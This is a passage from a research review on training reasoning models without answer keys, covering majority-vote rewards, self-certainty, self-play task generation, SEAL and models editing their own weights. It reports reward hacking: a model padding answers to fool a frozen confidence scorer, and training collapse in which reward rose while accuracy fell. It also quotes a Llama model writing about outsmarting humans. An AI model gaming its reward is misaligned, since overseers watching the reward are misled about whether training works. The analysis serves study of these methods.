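The trained models also beat the base model's majority vote. On AMC, an easier competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than its base model's accuracy when voting over 16 answers. Zuo and colleagues wrote that the model "lifts itself up by its own bootstraps".

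Some of the improvement probably had a simpler cause. Before training, the same small model scored 25.9% on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% on those of medium difficulty, which would be odd if a lack of mathematical ability was holding it back. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, and training cut the average to 624, so the model may have learned mainly to finish its answers.

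### How a wrong vote can give right rewards

When training on AIME 2024 began, the majority vote was right on only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards matched those an answer key would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose the correct answer is 5, and of 16 samples, two give 5, three give 3, and the other 11 each give a different wrong answer. Although 3 wins the vote, those 11 samples still correctly get a reward of 0, so 11 of the 16 rewards are right.

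This explains why wrong votes do limited harm, but not how they could help. In the example, GRPO gives each answer of 3 an advantage of about 2.1 and every other answer, including both correct ones, about −0.5, so training reinforces only the wrong answer. Any improvement has to come from the questions where the vote is right, and from what the model learns there that carries over to the other questions.

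Theory supports this reading. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on the vote for a single question makes the model's most likely answer even more likely, whether it is right or wrong. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,024 samples per question in which the majority answer never changed in 200 training iterations. Voting accuracy did rise in TTRL, so either the questions influenced one another through the model's shared weights, as they seem to have done in PaLM, or more samples came to contain a readable answer.

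### Intuitor and self-certainty

Voting only works when answers are short enough to match exactly. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used the model's confidence instead, which can score any text. Their method, Intuitor, gives an answer o to a question q the score

self-certainty(o | q) = −(1 / (|o| · |V|)) Σ_i Σ_j log( |V| · p_i(j) )

Here |o| is the number of tokens in the answer, |V| is the number in the model's vocabulary, and p_i(j) is the probability the model gives token j at position i. The score measures how far the model's predictions are, on average, from giving every token equal probability. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities score 0, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score about 0.4, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score about 2.1. GRPO compares the scores of seven answers to the same problem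 and reinforces the more confident ones.

The table shows accuracy (%) for Qwen2.5-3B after training on MATH problems with three different rewards. The last two benchmarks test programming, which was not part of the training.

| Benchmark | Before training | Known answers | Majority vote | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.3 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | 54.4 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
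| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 23.6 | 34.1 | 29.9 | 41.6 |

The paper's abstract claims that Intuitor matches training with known answers on mathematics. In this model it came within two to four points.

The programming gains are more surprising, but the one on LiveCodeBench depended on the penalty for moving away from the base model. With a much weaker penalty the score was 9.0%, and with none it was 8.1%, no better than before training. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, training with known answers did about as well as Intuitor on LiveCodeBench, although Intuitor still led by about four points on CRUXEval-O. Part of the gap between the two methods in the small model may come from how well the models follow instructions. In one printed example, the model trained on known answers returned the prompt's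 placeholder, "YOUR CODE HERE", instead of a program.

Zhao and colleagues also tried scoring confidence with a frozen copy of the base model. By about step 100, the trained model had learned to raise its score by adding an extra, already solved problem to its answer, and accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the current model did the scoring, but the main runs on the small models lasted only 58 steps, or one pass through the MATH problems.

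### Learning to agree on a wrong answer

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran vote-based training for longer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on others. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. On two of the sets, its best accuracy matched that of training with known answers.

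The largest set, DAPO, has 17,398 competition problems. Accuracy on the test problems peaked after 400 to 600 steps of training on this set and then collapsed, while training with known answers kept improving the model. By step 1,200, the model answered every question with a few random words and the number 1. For example, when asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5 (the answer is 8), the trained model wrote "espionage" and then 1, whereas the base model had started on a sensible solution.

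The reward is highest when all the answers to a question agree, and the model guaranteed that agreement by giving the same answer to every question. The average reward rose sharply as accuracy fell, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought training was going well.

Other groups have seen the same failure. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines under majority voting in three more Qwen models. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a question about a spinning wheel. In at least these two cases, the model could still solve the problem, but its final answer no longer depended on its reasoning.

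TTRL avoided this collapse in its main experiments, and Shafayat and colleagues suspect this was because its test sets were small. When they trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, the model soon settled on one answer to each question. Every sample then earned the same reward, so the model had nothing left to learn from. A large dataset keeps supplying new questions on which the samples disagree, and the model can easily make them agree by giving a stock answer.

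They found three ways to avoid the collapse:

- Stop early. Known answers to just 1% of the DAPO problems were enough to find the peak.
- Take the votes once, from the base model, and keep them fixed. This did about as well as updating them and was more stable.
- Train only on the easiest third of the problems. Choosing the ones where the base model's samples agreed most needs no known answers, and the model stayed stable for three passes through the data.

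Fixed votes helped here, even though a fixed scorer failed in Intuitor. A fixed vote is a particular answer to a particular question, so a model can't earn the reward by answering 1 every time. But a fixed confidence scorer will rate any text, so the model can find text that the scorer overrates.

### Random rewards and contaminated benchmarks

In June 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues published *Spurious Rewards*, which cast doubt on many of these gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Rewarding deliberately wrong answers also helped. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards.

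Shao and colleagues attributed the gain from random rewards to clipping, which limits how far one batch can change a probability. Without clipping, random rewards would push each answer up as often as down, so the effects should cancel out on average. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.9, the upper limit is 1.2 times that, or 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping only limits decreases, at 0.72. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which Shao and colleagues thought useful for these problems.

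Researchers still disagree about this explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. *Checking the Checkers* also cites work arguing that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that random rewards help strong models of any family.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Mingqi Wu and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler cause, contamination, meaning that Qwen2.5 had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. If a model has partly memorized a benchmark, almost any training that makes its output more consistent might raise its score.

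They also generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in any training data. On these problems, correct rewards produced steady gains, but random and wrong rewards did not. Long arithmetic is a different task from competition mathematics, so this comparison alone is not conclusive. But the gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after Qwen2.5 came out.

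*Exploration vs Exploitation* responds that its training problems are not in the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This covers only the training problems, so the model may still have seen the test problems.

A gain on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math is therefore weak evidence for any self-generated reward. The fair comparison is with the same model trained on random rewards, which may already score 20 points higher than the base model. TTRL's best-known result has this weakness, since it used Qwen2.5-Math on AIME 2024, a competition held months before the model's release. The peak that Shafayat and colleagues reported for Qwen2.5-Math is open to the same doubt. Memorized answers can't explain the collapse they reported, in which the model answers 1 to everything, and which also happened with Qwen3-14B-Base.

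### Gains outside Qwen

Voting and confidence have also worked on other models. TTRL's results for four of them, in per cent before and after training, were:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.0 → 13.3 | 19.4 → 31.3 | 43.9 → 61.6 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 → 0.0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B | 51.7 → 69.2 | 81.6 → 88.9 | 89.6 → 90.9 |

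The first three models gained 10 to 18 points on MATH-500, which is substantial but well short of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 37. The AIME scores of the same three models changed by two problems or fewer.

Intuitor raised OLMo-2 7B from 30.2% to 37.2% on MATH, almost the same as the 37.4% from training with known answers. OLMo-2's training data is public, so anyone can search it for test problems. Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B with random rewards, a control that Qwen results need. This severely damaged the model in their setup, so Intuitor's gains on it did come from the confidence signal. Intuitor's programming gains did not carry over to OLMo-2, which scored 2.3% on LiveCodeBench before training and 2.8% after, and fell slightly on CRUXEval-O.

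These methods work only if the base model already has some competence. Intuitor left the pretrained version of Llama-3.2-3B near zero on MATH. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped Llama on only two kinds of logic puzzle. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which trained OLMo-2 on random rewards, proposes an explanation for both families, which is that such training can make a skill more usable if the model can already produce it from the information in the prompt. On this view, the effect can occur in any model, and Qwen is an extreme case.

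### When label-free training stays stable

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) partly explains the collapse. It cites a finding from the same year that training on 128 problems or fewer was stable, while sets of 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. It attributes this to changes that move every answer in the same direction, such as a general preference for the answer 1. Every question reinforces such a change, so the reinforcement grows with the number of questions, whereas a change that helps the model agree with itself on one question is reinforced by that question alone. Removing this shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it caused collapse again. Base models with more varied output were also at greater risk.

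Several methods try to make the vote more reliable. *Co-rewarding* uses votes on rephrased versions of each question, and its voting accuracy stayed stable in the models where ordinary voting declined. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and otherwise focuses on ruling out unlikely answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with a tool before counting votes, so a popular wrong answer can lose. This reintroduces an external verifier but still doesn't require an answer key.

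Stability is also less impressive if the model has simply stopped learning. On the easy DAPO problems, the average reward soon reached about 0.9, so the model probably avoided collapse partly because it was hardly changing.

There is still no accepted rule for predicting when a vote can replace an answer key. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) says it is unsettled when label-free training works, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) notes that the field lacks a formal account of when such labels are reliable.

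## Models that write their own tasks and training data, 2025 to 2026

Majority votes and confidence scores can replace an answer key, but people still have to write the questions. In 2025, several groups had models write the questions too, or write their own training text. By November 2026, two groups had used a language model to edit weights directly, without any training.

### Absolute Zero

In May 2025, Andrew Zhao, Yiran Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model in two roles. As proposer it writes programming tasks, and as solver it attempts them. Each task is built from a short program, an input and the output that the program returns. The three kinds of task each hide a different part. With a program that squares a number, they would be:

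- Deduction: given the program and the input 3, predict the output, 9.
- Abduction: given the program and the output 9, find an input that produces it. Both 3 and −3 are correct.
- Induction: given pairs of inputs and outputs, such as 2 and 4, and a description in words, write the program.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes only the program and the input. A Python interpreter runs the program, and its output becomes the known answer. The system rejects programs that crash, return nothing, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs. For induction, the proposer takes an earlier program and writes new inputs and a description. The solver receives half of the resulting input-output pairs and writes a program, which Python tests on the other half, so a program that only lists the cases it was given will fail.

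The solver earns a reward for a correct answer and a penalty for a wrong or badly formatted one. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of several attempts in which the solver succeeds:

reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

A task that the solver always or never solves therefore receives no reward. The formula gives the highest rewards to tasks that the solver rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, a task solved once receives 0.875, and a task solved four times receives 0.5.

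The researchers supplied one example to start the loop, a function that returns its input unchanged. Valid tasks go into a collection, and the proposer's prompt includes a few of them with an instruction to write something different. The training algorithm resembles GRPO, except that it compares each reward with the average for the same role and kind of task instead of with the rewards for other answers to the same question.

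The table shows average percentage scores on three programming benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, before and after training. The overall score is the mean of the programming and mathematics averages.

| Model | Programming | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
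| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |

The larger Qwen models gained more, and most of the gain was in mathematics, although every training task was about code. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning practised on code carries over to other subjects. The models probably had some of the mathematical ability already. Both of the larger coding models started below the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 27.5% in mathematics before this training. Even random rewards can raise mathematics scores in Qwen2.5 models. Llama gained only 3.4 points, though training it on human-written mathematics problems added just 3.8.

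The 7-billion-parameter coding model scored 1.8 points higher overall than the best earlier model in the comparison, which had trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems. That lead depends on combining two subjects, because in mathematics alone three models trained on curated problems did better, the best of them scoring 45.8%. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B rose from 39.8% to 46.8% overall, about the same as the 46.7% scored by Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. Matching that score without a curated problem set is an achievement, but it also suggests that conventional tuning could bring out much of the same ability.

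Training the model to propose tasks helped less than training it to solve them. When the researchers trained only the solver and prompted an untrained proposer to write tasks, the general-purpose model still reached 45.4%. Training the proposer as well added 1.4 points, out of a total gain of 7.

### What "zero data" leaves in

The "zero" in the title refers to the problem set used in this stage of training. The base model had already learned from an enormous amount of human-written text and code, and without that it could not write a sensible program or predict what one does. People also chose the three kinds of task, the prompts, the reward formulas and the list of banned packages.

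The interpreter contributes the most because it applies the rules of Python correctly every time, however confident the model is in a wrong answer. This makes it an external verifier in the same sense as the rules of chess. Absolute Zero removes the need for people to write problems and answers, but only in subjects where a machine can work out the answer to any problem the model invents. Zhao and colleagues suggest other sources of feedback, including formal mathematics, simulated worlds and the real world, but most of these would be slower or less certain than running a few lines of Python.

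They also say the loop can be repeated indefinitely. On tests similar to the training tasks, the 3-billion-parameter model appeared to level off within about 200 steps, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were still improving.

Zhao and colleagues reported a safety concern they called the "uh-oh moment". While working on a task, the Llama model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They saw several such passages, only in Llama, and concluded that a system that writes its own curriculum still needs oversight. The passage is weak evidence of a dangerous goal, because language models can produce lines like this from the fiction and commentary in their pretraining data. It is also impossible to tell from a printed example whether self-play made such lines more likely.

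### Inventing questions without an interpreter

In August 2025, Chengsong Huang and colleagues introduced R-Zero, which applies the same idea to questions whose answers an interpreter can't check. One copy of a model, the challenger, writes questions, and another copy, the solver, answers each of them many times. The solver's most common answer becomes the training label. The challenger gets the highest reward for questions that split the solver's answers about evenly.

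A majority vote is also least trustworthy on the questions that divide the solver. On one question, half of the solver's answers might be correct and the rest scattered, while on another, half might share the same mistake and 30% be correct. Both questions earn the challenger the same reward, but the second trains the solver to repeat its mistake. In Absolute Zero, Python would have given both questions the right label. The better the challenger gets at finding questions that divide the solver, the less accurate the labels are likely to be, and the next round starts with a solver trained on those labels. This adds to the risk of collapse that majority-vote training already carries on fixed sets of questions.

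The later system *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge as a third role. *MM-Zero* (2026) extends self-written tasks to models that work with images. It raised the visual mathematics score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds. Average accuracy was still rising after five rounds, when it reached 56.6%. Improvement continued for more rounds than in the self-judged loops that *Mind the Gap* tested on GSM8K, but five rounds are too few to rule out a later plateau.

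*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) again takes feedback from outside the model, using software that computes the best solution to each task. The tasks are optimization problems, such as finding the cheapest way to meet a set of requirements. The trained model averaged 81.6% over six benchmarks, compared with 69.1% for a version that was never trained to solve the problems. As in Absolute Zero, the method depends largely on choosing a subject where software can determine the correct answer.

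### SEAL, a model that writes its own study notes

According to the information argument, a closed loop can't learn a new fact about the world. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) avoided this limit with SEAL, a system that gives a model new text and has it decide how to learn from that text. They argued that methods based on votes or self-assigned scores are limited by the model's current ability to evaluate its answers, and that learning from external data is more powerful.

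The model writes a "self-edit", which is training text and sometimes also settings for the training. It doesn't alter any weights itself. Ordinary fine-tuning does that in the inner of two loops:

1. Show the model a passage, and have it list several implications of what the passage says.
2. Fine-tune the model on the passage and the list, using a small set of added weights to keep the update cheap.
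3. Take the passage away, and test the updated model on questions about it.

The outer loop teaches the model to write better self-edits. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five self-edits, and the researchers run the inner loop separately on each. They keep the self-edit that raises the test score most and fine-tune the model to write more like it. This method is ReST-EM, except that it rewards improvement in the updated model instead of a correct answer. The researchers had also tried GRPO, but it was unstable.

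Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL with Qwen2.5-7B on passages from SQuAD, a set of short texts with questions. The table gives the model's percentage accuracy when it learned one passage at a time and when it learned 200 together.

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
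| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0 | 43.8 |

The paper's headline result is the rise from 33.5% to 47.0%. Of that gain, 6.2 points came from having the untrained model write implications, and the other 7.3 came from learning to write better ones. When the model studied 200 passages at once, this learning added only 2.8 points. After two rounds of the outer loop, SEAL's notes were slightly better than those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model. Further rounds brought diminishing returns.

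In one printed example, the self-edits became more detailed as training went on. Zweiger and colleagues found that prompting for longer self-edits also helped, but training still raised the score by a similar margin on top of that prompt, so length doesn't fully explain the gain.

The second experiment used puzzles from ARC, in which a solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Here the self-edit was a choice of settings, such as whether to add rotated and flipped copies of the examples, how fast to train and for how long. The success rate of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 20% with untrained self-edits to 72.5% after two-loop training.

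That figure comes from eight test puzzles with five self-edits each, so 72.5% is 29 successes out of 40, and 20% is eight. Zweiger and colleagues had chosen puzzles that the model could solve under the best known settings, which people had worked out in earlier research. Those settings solved all eight, so a single configuration was enough for every puzzle, and SEAL got part of the way to finding it.

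### What the coverage of SEAL left open

The SEAL paper encouraged a broader reading of self-improvement because it described a possible future in which models keep learning from academic papers after web text runs out. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes* described the goal as "lasting internal change" and quoted Jyothish Pari, one of the lead researchers, as saying that they wanted a model "that can keep improving itself".

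Zweiger and colleagues also tested SEAL on repeated updates. They gave the model one passage after another, updated it each time and retested it on the earlier passages. Accuracy on those passages gradually fell as updates accumulated, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, although the model didn't collapse. SEAL had not been trained to retain earlier updates, and the researchers list several possible remedies.

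Computing time is another limit. Scoring one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because it means fine-tuning and testing a whole model, whereas checking a mathematical answer against a key takes almost no time. Even with a fairly small model and short passages, a round of 50 passages with five self-edits each would take two to three hours if run one at a time.

The outer loop also needs questions with known answers about every passage it trains on, and most text has none. Zweiger and colleagues propose having the model write the questions while it can still see the passage. This would make the method usable on any text, but the model would be writing the questions used to test it, and a misreading of the passage could end up in both the notes and the questions.

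### Editing weights directly

In SEAL, the model writes text and an ordinary training algorithm changes the weights. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT described an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra itself changed the weights of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, without training it. Astra accessed the model through Python, studied its answers to practice problems and decided which weights to alter.

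The small model kept repeating pieces of its reasoning, and 93% of its answers on MATH-500 hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra traced the repetition to a pattern in two layers and changed 131,072 weights, 0.016% of the total. The share of answers that hit the limit fell to 33.1%, and accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, according to *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 13.8% to 67.1%.

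The edit removed an obstacle but didn't add mathematical knowledge. The MIT group tried the same approach on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck in loops, and found no significant improvement. The model's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single cause in the weights that an edit could fix.

Some observers nevertheless speculated that a future system could edit its own weights and set off runaway improvement, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*. The article notes that the edited models were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who was not involved, thought that Astra could probably edit them only because it had trained on accounts of people doing the same.

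### A model that edits itself

Later that month, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that a model had improved itself this way. The group, led from the University of Illinois, gave Qwen3.5-27B access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice mathematics problems and a Python session that blocked training. In each session the model could run itself up to 20 times, for example to compare its answers with and without an edit to its weights. It then submitted or withdrew the edit.

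In one session, the model compared its internal activity on answers that finished with its activity on answers that ran out of tokens. The average difference gives a direction, u, and the edit weakens what a layer writes along it:

W_new = W − α · u uᵀ W

Here W is a weight matrix that produces the layer's output, and u uᵀ W is the part of W whose output lies along u. The model set α to 0.05, which removes 5% of that part, and applied the edit to two matrices in one of its 64 layers. Accuracy on 490 new problems, with eight answers per problem, rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

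Fan and colleagues then added a safeguard. Before the model decided whether to submit an edit, their software tested the edit once on practice problems that the model could not otherwise use. In eight sessions with this safeguard, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. Two gave significant gains of 4.0 and 6.6 points, and the third gained 0.5 points, which could be chance. The best edit raised accuracy to 63.8%. It added 0.5 to one parameter in every layer of one type, after which fewer answers ran out of tokens.

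As in the MIT experiment, the gain came largely from answers that had previously failed to finish. In one case, the base model repeated a single sentence 549 times until it reached the length limit. In some others, it had already found the right result but continued generating text. The edits made the model more useful at a fixed answer length, but they are not evidence that it learned new mathematics.

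The gains over the eight sessions did not build on one another, although Fan and colleagues write that the model "only gets better". Every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before it, as The Rio Times also noted in *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). The 6.6-point gain therefore came from a single session. If the sessions were independent, three different gains would appear in rising order by chance one time in six.

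They also claim that the ability emerges with scale. Given the same tools, the 2-billion-parameter version made no edit. The 4-billion version broke itself and withdrew its edits, and the 9-billion version submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The smaller models mostly added random noise to their weights, while the largest measured first and acted on its test results. The evidence is limited to one family of models and a single session at each of the smaller sizes.

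In another experiment, the researchers damaged a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix with noise, after which the copy solved nothing. The undamaged model, told only that some values were corrupt, found the matrix and capped its extreme values. This raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the intact model. The repair also restored much of the copy's ability to answer questions about images, although the model had tested the repair only on text.

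This damage was easier to find than most faults would be. The noise was set at 200 times the matrix's usual variation because weaker noise had barely affected accuracy, and the largest corrupted value was 1,397 times the matrix's median. The model also capped values in 19 healthy matrices, which lowered accuracy. Changing only the damaged matrix would have brought accuracy to 55.0%.

Both the practice grades and the scores in the final check came from known answers, so the editing loop relied on an external verifier throughout. By 26 November, The Rio Times had found no independent replication. Fan and colleagues call their method a necessary step towards recursive self-improvement, but they leave for future work the most direct test of this, in which an edited model would run the next session on itself. They also recommend evaluating every such model for safety and approving it before anyone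 uses it.

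## Telling new ability from noise

The same rise in average accuracy can come from very different changes. If a model goes from 50 correct answers to 55 on a test of 100 problems, it may have gained five problems and lost none, or gained 30 and lost 25. Training may also have only made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time, without teaching it anything new.

Researchers therefore began to track individual problems, recording which ones a model could solve before and after training. This distinguishes problems the model can newly solve from those it can no longer solve and those it only solves more often. But both measurements are uncertain for every problem, so a chance difference can easily be mistaken for learning.

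### The expansion rate

Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, built a benchmark from problems that small open models fail even with many attempts. Their main measure, for a given number of attempts k, is

expansion rate = (problems that the trained model solves within k attempts and the base model does not) / (all problems in the test)

A matching shrinkage rate counts the problems that only the base model solves. On a test containing only problems the base model failed, shrinkage is impossible and the expansion rate equals the trained model's pass@k.

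The researchers started with 53,682 mathematics problems, mostly from competitions, and kept only those with whole-number answers and no figures. They then discarded any that a 7-billion-parameter model solved within 16 attempts, and sampled from the rest. To rule out errors in the answer key, they kept a problem only if one of two much stronger OpenAI models reached the listed answer. Then 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters tried each remaining problem 1,024 times. For 181 problems, at least one model failed every attempt, and for 41, all eleven base models did.

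The table shows how training changed the results on problems that each base model had failed.

| Trained model | Method | Failed by its base model | Solved after training | Expansion rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9 | 7.8 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 11 | 9.6 |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 6 | 5.2 |
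| Skywork-OR1 7B | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 66 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 77 | 66.4 |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly refines what small models can already do. The distilled models did far better, so the problems were learnable. However, the training recipes differ too much for a direct comparison. Skywork's developers used a higher temperature and other measures to keep its answers varied, which may explain its lead over the other three.

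Faulty grading can make a model seem to solve problems it couldn't solve before. One common grading program reads the first answer it finds, so a model that writes 20 and then corrects itself to 25, the right answer, gets no credit. If training only teaches the model to put its answer where the program will read it, the problem seems newly solved. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found seven such grading faults and accounted for them in their own tests.

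Luck is harder to rule out. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts on average. It has a 37% chance of failing all of its first 1,024 attempts, in which case the problem is counted as unsolved. With no further training, it then has a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in another 1,024 attempts. An expansion rate of 8% therefore means little without the rate for the same model retested without training.

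### An untrained model that seemed to learn

*Phantom Gains* (Xu et al., August 2026) took Qwen3-8B through three rounds of self-training and put an untrained copy, the frozen control, through the same evaluation. The control's weights never change, so any apparent gain or loss is measurement error. Every model answered each test problem 128 times.

The untrained model failed 25 of 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026 in all 128 attempts. When the researchers ran the same model again, it solved seven of the 25, an expansion rate of 28%. It solved each of the seven in only one of 128 attempts.

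Chance alone can make a model appear to have gained a new ability. A model that fails a problem 128 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If its true rate is 1% both before and after training, there is a 28% chance that it fails all 128 attempts in the first evaluation and a 72% chance that it succeeds at least once in 128 attempts in the second. About one in five such problems will therefore look newly solvable even though the model's success rate has not changed.

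Requiring two correct answers instead of one removes all seven false gains, but the untrained model still shows some expansion when compared with itself. Every training run in the study began with its own evaluation of the untrained model, so Xu and colleagues had eleven evaluations to compare with one another. Over all 110 ordered pairs, the average expansion rate was 17.6% when they required one correct answer, 5.8% when they required two, and 2.3% when they required three. One majority-vote run had scored 4.8% under the two-answer rule, less than the untrained model's 5.8%.

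Taking one answer per problem is worse, because answers can change between runs even with greedy decoding (temperature zero). In two runs on 200 problems from MATH-500, the untrained model went from right to wrong on nine problems and from wrong to right on six. A researcher who treated these runs as "before" and "after" training would wrongly report that training had taught the model to solve six problems and left it unable to solve nine others.

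Verdicts change between runs mainly because of batching, in which a server processes many requests together, very slightly altering the calculations. With 64 requests running at once, 16 of the 200 verdicts changed between runs, compared with four when requests ran one at a time. In one geometry problem, the two answers are identical for 1,523 characters. Then one reaches the correct 180 degrees, while the other relies on an assumption the figure doesn't support and reaches 120.

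Xu and colleagues instead classified each problem by its solve rate over 128 samples. A problem counted as solved at 59% or more and unsolved below 41%. Between those thresholds, it kept its earlier status. By this rule, the untrained model gained no problems and lost one of the same 200.

### The matched comparison

The study then compared several kinds of training on the same stream of problems, with 256 problems per round and roughly equal amounts of training data. All of them changed only a small set of added weights. They differed in where the verdict on each answer came from:

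- a majority vote over eight of the model's own answers;
- the known answers, as in STaR;
- an external teacher, gpt-oss-120b, whose solutions went into the training data if they matched the known answers;
- a majority vote again, but used as a reward, as in TTRL.

Xu and colleagues say the methods differ only in the source of the check. That is true of the first two, but in the teacher run the teacher also wrote the solutions, which makes it distillation. Xu and colleagues included that run to confirm that their test could detect a real improvement.

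For a baseline, they pooled the eleven evaluations of the untrained model, which gives 1,408 attempts per problem. They then tested whether each problem's solve rate after training was higher than chance would explain. Suppose the untrained model never solved a problem in 1,408 attempts, and the trained model solved it twice in 128. If the two correct answers had fallen at random among all 1,536 attempts, the chance of both landing in the last 128 would be

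(128 / 1,536) × (127 / 1,535) ≈ 0.7%

That probability is low enough to count the result as an improvement, even after correcting for testing 60 problems at once. A single correct answer would not be enough, because the chance of getting one is 8%. When the researchers treated each of the eleven evaluations of the untrained model in turn as the "after" result, the test showed no improvement in any of them.

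The table shows how much average accuracy changed from its initial value of about 18% and how many problems improved. Runs of the same method differ only in their seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training.

| Method and run | Accuracy change (points) | Never solved before (10 problems) | Solved 1 to 5 times (12) | Solved more often (38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, run 1 | +3.3 | 0 | 2 | 17 |
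| Majority vote, run 2 | −1.5 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Majority vote, run 3 | +0.7 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Known answers | +1.8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Vote as reward | +1.6 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Teacher, run 1 | +13.0 | 3 | 7 | 26 |
| Teacher, run 2 | +14.7 | 4 | 7 | 26 |
| Teacher, run 3 | +15.8 | 2 | 6 | 25 |

Of the 22 problems that the base model rarely or never solved, training with the teacher improved results on 8 to 11, while self-training improved results on 0 to 2. This difference is very unlikely to be chance, and the teacher's larger overall gain doesn't fully explain it. In a regression that allowed for each method's overall gain, the odds of success on these problems rose nearly seven times as much with the teacher as with known answers alone.

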